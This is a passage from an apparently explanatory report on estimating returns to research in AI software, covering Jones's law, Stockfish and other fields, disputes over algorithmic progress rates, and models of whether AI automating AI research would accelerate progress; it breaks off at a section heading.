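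The regression estimates β and λ from the growth rate, level of technology and level of effort in each period. The periods must be short enough that effort hardly changes within any of them. Technology must also improve in every period, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. The method therefore does not work for American total factor productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

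Maximum likelihood estimation adds random noise to Jones's law and finds the values of β and λ that make the observed record most probable. It can handle setbacks and sudden jumps, but it needs plenty of data and a realistic model of the noise. The noise can be modeled as independent for each unit of research, in which case it tends to cancel out when effort is high, or as shared by all research done at the same moment. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of β, λ and *r*.

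Bayesian estimation starts with a wide range of plausible values for β and λ and narrows it with whatever data exist, even a single growth rate. With so little data, the result depends partly on the starting range, and nobody can check whether Jones's law fits the field.

### Stockfish

Computer chess has the best data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho took their daily test counts from Fishtest, the shared platform on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. For progress, they had 255 observations of the program's rating between 2013 and 2024, which they converted into computing power with the formula

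gain in efficiency = e^(rating gain / 143).

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling. The researchers chose a noise model that allows for large upward jumps like the one in 2020.

| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31 per cent at first, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 per cent. In the long run, twice as many tests make the program about 1.8 times as efficient. The estimate of *r* is just over one standard error below 1, so the true value could be somewhat above 1.

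Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second would make *r* about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value.

The low λ explains much of this gap. Under the fitted law, 23 per cent annual growth in tests can sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved much faster than that, so the law implies its progress should slow. Near the balanced path, λ times the growth of effort is 0.09, so a gap between the actual and the sustainable rate halves only every 7.7 years. The record covers about eleven years, which is too short for the average growth rate to settle near the sustainable rate. The jump in 2020 raised that average further.

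The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it leaves out the time developers spend devising and writing changes. If developers began to run more tests per idea, measured effort would grow faster than actual effort, and the estimate of *r* would be too low. Epoch AI still gives Stockfish more weight than any other field because the data for other fields are much worse.

### Fields with a single growth rate

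For many kinds of software, the only available figure is an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied the Bayesian method to four such fields:

- computer vision, in which programs recognise what an image shows
- reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error
- SAT solvers, which work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula
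- linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as a production schedule

They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, according to the OpenAlex database. The growth in authors shown in the table follows from the efficiency doubling time and the ratio of growth rates.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Growth in authors, a year | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% interval for r |
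|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That field also has the roughest measure of progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho inferred its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Some SAT problems became easier much faster than that, and others much more slowly.

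The intervals are surprisingly narrow for estimates from a single growth rate. Before seeing any data, the researchers allowed *r* to lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 38. One observation narrowed the range for computer vision to a factor of three. The range narrowed this much because they chose starting assumptions under which effort and efficiency typically both grow at steady exponential rates. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are therefore close to the ratio of growth rates.

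For linear programming, the median is well below the ratio. The researchers warn that, with this method, slow progress tends to count partly as evidence of low returns, so their starting assumptions may have lowered this estimate. The intervals also depend on the number of authors being the correct measure of effort. If it is not, the true *r* could easily lie outside them.

### How the count of researchers changes the slope

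Computer vision shows how much depends on that count. If efficiency doubles every nine months, its continuous growth rate is 0.693 divided by 0.75, or 0.924 a year. An increase of 89 per cent a year in the number of authors is a continuous rate of 0.637. Then

r = 0.924 / 0.637 = 1.45.

The 89 per cent applies only to people whose papers were about both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was a young field in 2012, so the number of authors could grow quickly from a small base. The number of people in computer vision as a whole probably grew more slowly. The next table keeps the gain in efficiency the same and varies only the growth in researchers, using hypothetical rates except for the 89 per cent.

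| Growth in researchers, a year | r |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 89% | 1.45 |
| 150% | 1.0 |

The same programs and the same efficiency gain could produce any of these slopes, depending on whose effort is counted. A broad count gives a high *r* because it includes a group that was already large at the start, while a narrow count gives a low *r*, partly because it treats someone who switches from an older method to deep learning as entirely new effort.

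The right count depends on whose work improved the programs. If deep learning drew heavily on earlier research in computer vision, a narrow count leaves out much of that effort and exaggerates how fast the total grew. If most vision researchers worked on problems that had no effect on training efficiency, the broad count is misleading. With frequent data, one could test which count predicts progress better, but a single growth rate isn't enough.

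Research effort in chess is ambiguous in the same way, because one could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The choice matters less in an old field, where a narrow group is less likely to have grown from almost nothing.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a broader estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They begin with the figures for Stockfish and the other four fields, and give computer vision the most weight because it is closest to modern AI.

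Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate of *r* for algorithms of all kinds. A study of many families of algorithms found that, on large problems, the median family became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold, the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, and the number of master's degrees about 20-fold. They treat the growth in jobs and degrees as roughly 7 per cent a year and divide 28 by 7, which gives an *r* of about 4.

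With continuous rates, as in the computer vision example, *r* is 4.4 if one counts jobs and 3.4 if one counts bachelor's degrees. Using the median affects the result far more than the choice between these counts. Close to half of the families saw almost no improvement on large problems, so the median lies near the edge of the stagnant group. If slightly more families had stagnated, the same method would have given an *r* of about zero. Eth and Davidson recommend particular caution with this estimate.

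They then make three adjustments to the overall picture:

1. Some improvements multiply the gains from better training methods. Examples are techniques that adapt a model after its main training and techniques that let it produce answers faster. These might raise *r* by up to a factor of two.
2. New abilities also matter, and efficiency figures don't fully capture them. This might raise *r* by another factor of two.
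3. Past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. If hardware stayed fixed, *r* would be lower.

The first two adjustments lead to a best guess of about 1 to 4. The third reduces it to about 0.5 to 2.

These adjustments are judgements, since nobody has measured any of the three effects. The first two raise progress without raising effort. If new groups of researchers developed the additional techniques, their work should also be counted as effort, and *r* would rise by less than the adjustment suggests. The final range includes 1, so it is still unclear whether efficiency grows faster or slower than cumulative effort.

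Eth and Davidson argue that a software slope of 1 to 4 would not be extraordinary, because Davidson had earlier estimated slopes of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips that AI companies use. They add that the hardware estimates may be somewhat too high.

They also acknowledge that the evidence that AI follows a power law at all is weak. Their most direct evidence is that AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both grown roughly exponentially. Two such trends form a straight line on a log-log plot whether or not one causes the other, as Sahal showed for prices and output.

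### Disagreement about the speed of progress

Estimates of *r* for language models would differ even if everyone agreed on the growth of effort, because estimates of the models' yearly improvement differ. The table shows the ratio of growth rates for several combinations of the two.

| Efficiency gain, a year | r if effort grows by 50% a year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
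|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 20-fold | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Published central estimates of the efficiency gain range from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), is 3-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64.

These figures come from two kinds of method. The more direct kind measures how much training compute successive models needed to reach a given level of performance. Few models are suitable for this comparison, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or about a 240-million-fold gain in a year.

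The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and time. Epoch AI's Anson Ho acknowledges that his model assumed all companies had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

Estimates can be too low because most leave out much of the progress in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a basic model into an assistant or teach it to reason. They can also be too high because developers may tune models to do well on well-known tests. Ho's best guess is that progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

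Ho writes that replacing a 3-fold yearly gain with a 10-fold one should raise estimates of *r* several-fold. But *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 10 is about 2.1 times that of 3, so *r* would only roughly double if the growth of effort stayed the same.

The two growth rates must also cover the same period. Ho suspects that progress may have accelerated in recent years. If so, dividing a recent rate of progress by an older growth rate of effort would overstate *r* unless effort was still growing at the old rate.

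Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because each may be right or wrong for different reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly coincide. One is that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance halves every eight months. Another is an informal guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a fourfold gain each year. The third, from *The Price of Progress*, is a gain of about threefold, based on the price of running a model.

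### Gains that grow with compute

A more fundamental question is whether the measured gains came from continuing research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error.

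Most innovations made little difference. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9 times. The total was still less than 100 times after adding other studies' estimates for innovations the researchers did not test.

They found larger gains only when they extrapolated the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to the scale of the leading models. Switching from the "Kaplan" to the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also produced a gain that depends on scale. The next table gives their reconstruction for the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023.

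| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total. The reconstructed gain is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the original estimate. Using the lower figure would reduce *r* by just under 30 per cent if the growth of effort stayed the same.

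Separating research from compute has the larger effect on *r*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* analyzes an earlier version of these results and considers what would have happened if every training run since 2017 had used only 10^18 operations. By 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, which would halve *r*, so a slope of 1.6 would fall to 0.8. Most of the remaining progress would come from a single invention, the Transformer.

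The slope also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. As developers increase training compute, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. If research effort doubled each year, *r* for these models would be 0.7 by the first comparison and zero by the second.

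The constant factor of two may be too simple. Forethought cites later estimates that a mixture of experts is 7 to 20 times as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at large scale, and that this advantage keeps growing. If these estimates are right, compute growth accounts for even more of the measured progress.

The exact figures are uncertain because the 352-fold gain relies on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 per cent.

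Research still deserves some credit for the gains at large scale, because additional compute would have brought much less improvement without the Transformer. The Transformer would also have been much less valuable without the additional compute, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. The higher slope may be the relevant one for a forecast in which compute keeps growing as before, while the lower slope is a better starting point if compute stays fixed.

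Even the lower slope may not carry over to larger models. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute could make new kinds of improvement possible, or make existing ones easier to notice. An innovation that barely beats a well-tuned older method in a small experiment may be obviously better in a large one. Past returns at one scale might then be little help in predicting returns at another, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

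### Gains from better data

Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress comes from training data. AI companies have replaced much of the raw web text with carefully filtered text and with examples that other AI systems generate. But Beren sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, for example through new designs and better reinforcement learning methods.

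*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, supports the argument at small scale with a controlled experiment. They trained models with different combinations of old and new publicly available methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold.

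The newest method and data together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, a gain of 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give a factor of 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined innovations. An estimate of *r* that multiplies separately measured gains will therefore tend to be too high, which is also a risk for Eth and Davidson's first adjustment. If effort doubled every year, the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year would imply an *r* of about 0.65.

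This rate may not apply to the leading models. Patel and Han point out that filtering could matter less for large models, which can learn from more text of lower quality. If so, the benefit of better data shrinks with scale, while that of the Transformer grows. They also think the main value of better model designs was to let very large training runs proceed without breaking down. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't capture this progress, because it only compares the compute needed for a result that the old method could also reach.

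If data is the main source of progress, the usual counts of researchers leave out much of the effort. Companies pay contractors to write, check and organise training material, and few of these contractors publish papers on AI. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers grows by 50 per cent, *r* appears to be 2.7. But if total effort, including work on data, doubles each year, *r* is only 1.6.

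Some apparent efficiency gains also come from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 33-fold efficiency gain this implies leaves out the compute used to train the large model, without which the small one could not exist. Such omissions overstate the rate of progress and *r*.

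Data may also affect whether the line stays straight. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same large archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. Unless new or artificial data can replace that archive, data improvements will eventually produce smaller gains for each doubling of effort. But finding better data often means training many small models and comparing the results, which AI systems might be able to do quickly.

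### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests avoid some of these measurement problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Because the target stays the same, improvements in the record directly measure progress on that task. The model is also small, so gains that appear only in very large models can't inflate the result.

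Effort is much harder to measure, because a list of records omits the failed attempts. Plotting the best time against the number of records can therefore hide rising difficulty. If each record cut the best time by the same percentage on average, as in Kortum's search model, the logarithm of the best time would fall in a straight line with each new record, even if the first records took ten attempts each and the later ones took a thousand.

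A curve can also flatten over calendar time without participants running out of ideas. With constant effort, each doubling of speed takes longer than the last, so the curve would flatten even if *r* stayed the same. It would flatten sooner if participants lost interest and did less work.

A bend on log-log axes, with cumulative effort on the horizontal axis, would be better evidence of falling returns, but it could have a simple mechanical cause. For example, the curve would bend if 2 minutes of a 40-minute training run went to steps that nobody could shorten, while the time for everything else fell in inverse proportion to cumulative effort.

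| Cumulative effort (start = 1) | Training time | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | – |
| 10 | 5.8 minutes | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.4 minutes | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 minutes | 0.07 |

The slope falls almost to zero, even though participants are as good as ever at improving the part they can change. Applying that final slope to AI research in general would be far too pessimistic, because the contest's participants, unlike other researchers, cannot move on to larger models, different data or new tasks.

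## When AI supplies the research effort

Better technology has rarely produced more researchers directly. AI research could be different, because once AI systems can do the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them, which increases the effort behind further progress. Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on *r* and on how much the research also requires computers for experiments.

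### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the stock of compute, written *K*, is fixed. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the compute that one copy needs, so twice as many copies can work at once. Research effort is then

I = c × K × A,

where *c* converts compute into researchers. Putting this into Jones's law gives

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (c × K × A)^λ = θ × (c × K)^λ × A^(λ − β).

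Everything on the right is constant except the last factor. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* exceeds 1, growth speeds up as technology improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, and if *r* is exactly 1, technology keeps growing at the same percentage rate. A larger stock of compute makes progress faster in all three cases but doesn't change which one applies.

In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

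| r | β | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time needed, relative to the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 12, 48, 192, 768 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling rises by less than a factor of two and slows down if it rises by more. For example, twice as many researchers take 0.7 times as long if the work rises 1.4-fold, and four times as long if it rises eightfold. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with both acceleration and slowdown, and we can't tell which to expect by arguing that harder ideas must cancel out rising effort.

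Taken literally, the law makes technology infinite after 41 months if *r* is 2, and after about nine years if *r* is 1.2. No real technology improves without limit, so the law must fail before then.

The *A* in this derivation is efficiency in running AI systems, not training them. Cunningham and colleagues show how to treat running and training as two technologies. Better training makes AI systems better at improving the software that runs them, and more efficient running makes more of them available for research on training. This additional feedback loop can make the whole system accelerate even if training research alone would slow down.

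### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and running more copies of an AI system does not provide more chips for experiments. If labour grows but experimental compute doesn't, the effect on progress depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more labour can go into planning experiments carefully so that fewer are needed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

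The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.00-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |

If labour and compute are complements, even unlimited labour can only double research effort in this example. If they are substitutes, effort eventually rises in proportion to labour, so the fixed stock of compute no longer limits it.

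In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for acceleration in each case. The conditions below use this report's notation, with *s* for labour's share of research spending.

| Relation between labour and compute | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | s × r above 1 |
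| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0 |

The last condition is much stricter than the others because it requires percentage gains to become easier as technology improves. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the middle case, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which would put the threshold for *r* at about 3.

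### Progress that compute produced

The same reasoning shows why estimates that count only researchers can be too high. Laboratories' compute grew along with their staff, and some of the progress came from the experiments that the extra compute allowed. Dividing all of the progress by the growth in staff attributes that part to researchers too.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill corrected for this in 2025, using figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. They put the continuous growth rates at 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff, and assumed 1.1 a year, or threefold annual growth, for algorithmic efficiency. They estimated from the split in spending between compute and staff that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort.

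| Assumption | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers produced all the progress | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Compute and researchers both contributed | 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) | 0.96 |
| Both contributed, but only labour grows from now on | 0.96 × 0.33 | 0.32 |

The naive figure is above the threshold, and the last is far below it. Ho and Whitfill apply the same threefold cut to their estimates based on counts of published papers, which puts all of their central estimates below 1. The estimate for computer vision falls from about 1.4 to about 0.5.

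The size of the cut depends on compute's share, which they guess is between 59 and 75 per cent, so the factor could be between about 2.4 and 4. It also depends on σ being 1. If labour and compute are substitutes, no lasting cut is necessary, and if they are complements, the feedback eventually stops whatever the value of *r*.

### Two estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The two inputs are substitutes if companies respond by using so much more compute that its share of spending rises, and complements if its share falls. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices across 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

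| What counts as the second input | σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for data problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The first estimate implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute. In the second, experiments become more expensive as the leading models grow, even though each unit of compute becomes cheaper. Companies have spent more on compute despite the rising price of experiments, which suggests that they cannot easily use labour instead. The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

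Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the leading models should not have changed the result.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and the economists applied this ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The level of the ratio does not affect σ, but a change in it over time would.

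The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation the economists fitted, so the near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence that the equation is right.

Even strong complementarity might not stop the feedback if better algorithms reduced the compute that experiments need. Suppose researchers can test their ideas on a model of fixed capability, so that doubling *A* halves the compute per test. Labour and the number of experiments then both double with *A*, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold returns to *r* = 1. This argument fails if useful experiments have to scale with the best models. Doubling *A* then makes the leading model more capable and the experiments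 more demanding, so the number of experiments stays the same. The dispute about compute is therefore partly about whether results from small models carry over to large ones. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI systems take over all AI research while compute stays fixed. It assumes σ is 1 and gives labour and compute equal weight. Its *r* already allows for fixed compute, so applying Ho and Whitfill's reduction would count that effect twice. The paper starts with an estimate of *r* from computer vision and adjusts it in five steps.

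| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Greater efficiency also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The simulation draws *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, so *r* has about a 60 per cent chance of starting above 1.

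The reduction in *r* for experimental compute, from 4 to 3, is small for a model that gives compute half the weight. Forethought argues that growing compute has not increased the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models, and that improvements after the main training need fewer large experiments. Changing this reduction alone could move the median below the threshold. If that step had halved *r* and the later steps had reduced it by the same proportions, the median would be about 0.8. If it had divided *r* by three, the median would be about 0.5.

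Progress in the simulation also speeds up suddenly when automation arrives. Thirty AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each human researcher, so labour rises 900-fold. In the simulation's growth model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the speed of progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate one another's work and run short of compute. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold, since faster thinking does not cause duplication. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. After comparing this with surveys of researchers, Forethought uses a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

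This jump can matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. In the simulation, software efficiency doubles every three months before automation, and an eightfold jump cuts this to about 11 days. With the median value for crowding, each later doubling takes 3 per cent less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 5 per cent more if *r* is 0.8. Ignoring the gradual fall in *r*, a thousandfold gain would take about 98 days in the first case and 146 in the second, compared with two and a half years at the old speed. The two cases differ greatly only after many more doublings.

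Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of progress within a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of ten years' worth. Progress eventually stops in every run because software reaches a ceiling, somewhere between a million and 10^16 times its starting efficiency. The researchers based this ceiling on comparisons with human learning and a good deal of guesswork, and they call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

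### When compute keeps growing

Fixed compute is a useful assumption for isolating software, but AI companies are buying more chips every year. If compute grows at a steady rate *k*, the AI workforce grows at *k* plus the growth rate of *A*. For *r* below 1, balanced growth then gives

growth rate of A = r × k / (1 − r).

If the researchers were human and their number grew at the same rate *k*, *A* would grow at only r × k. The feedback therefore multiplies growth by 1/(1 − r), which is 1.5 if *r* is 1/3, 2 if it is 1/2 and 5 if it is 0.8. The feedback can still be important when *r* is below 1, even though such an *r* rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute.

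The growth of compute may itself depend on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which AI systems automate work, the additional output pays for more chips and research, and these produce better AI. It applies Jones's law separately to software and hardware, each with its own values of θ, β and λ. If hardware performance per dollar and software efficiency both double, a given amount of effective compute costs a quarter as much. Software improvements apply to all chips already in use, unlike hardware improvements, which apply only to new chips.

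*GATE* defines research effort as total spending on research, so it does not capture the case in which AI labour multiplies but experimental compute does not. The model does include other constraints, such as rising costs when companies expand chip production too quickly, limits on how efficient hardware and software can become, and work that AI cannot yet do.

Cunningham and colleagues show that such investment loops add to the software loop. If software research contributes 0.6 and the investment loops contribute 0.5, the total of 1.1 is enough for acceleration, although neither would be enough alone. The investment loops are probably slower, since building a data centre takes longer than installing a new algorithm.

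### More capable researchers

A million copies of a weak model may be unable to do what one good researcher does, but the simple threshold treats AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in capability, which determines which tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which determines how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

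The tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can be at most

(1 − share of tasks that AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce on their own, where σ now measures substitution between tasks. With the paper's value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output at most sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold, and at 99 per cent it is more than 100,000-fold.

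Greater capability alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding AI labour. Lasting acceleration therefore requires the returns on both kinds of progress to exceed 1.

| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. Efficiency has a lower return than capability in 80 per cent of them, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The estimates for capability are based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months, and on an assumption about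 how many research tasks are longer than that. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters released in December 2025, treats coding labour and experimental compute as mild complements, with a σ of about 0.87, so additional coding eventually achieves little. But it also multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. More capable AI has better taste and gets more progress out of the same compute, which lets the feedback continue.

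In this model, research accelerates through taste alone only if each doubling of effective compute produces more than β doublings of taste. With one developer's median settings, it produces fewer, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations with that developer's settings, however, the doublings get faster. These figures depend heavily on how quickly AI systems improve at choosing experiments, which the developers had to estimate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

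### Measuring the loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues avoid specifying how labour, compute and AI combine. They ask how much an improvement in AI now increases the research effort behind the next one, and multiply three elasticities:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability).

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. If *r* is assumed to be about 1 and the last factor is 6.5, as estimated from the relation between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

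To see whether it does, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that they were about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have to be almost 12-fold.

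The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the engineers overestimated their gains, and the survey covered tasks that people do, which are only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose score is not part of the calculation.

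On the other hand, the threshold is too high if algorithmic efficiency improves faster than threefold a year. With Ho's best guess of tenfold and the same growth in effort, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. The calculation depends on the disputed speed of software progress as much as on the survey.

Another calculation uses the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. From older studies of how far extra running time can replace a better model, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one point on the index is worth roughly 16 to 35 per cent more AI labour. At 35 per cent, AI labour would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 16 per cent no share would be enough. No company publishes this share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research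 compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

That growth also weakens the estimate of *r*, because the economists assumed that AI labour was still a small part of research effort. They also note that the effect of better models on research is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the next one.

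Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect these temporary accelerations because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

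### Signs of the feedback in 2026

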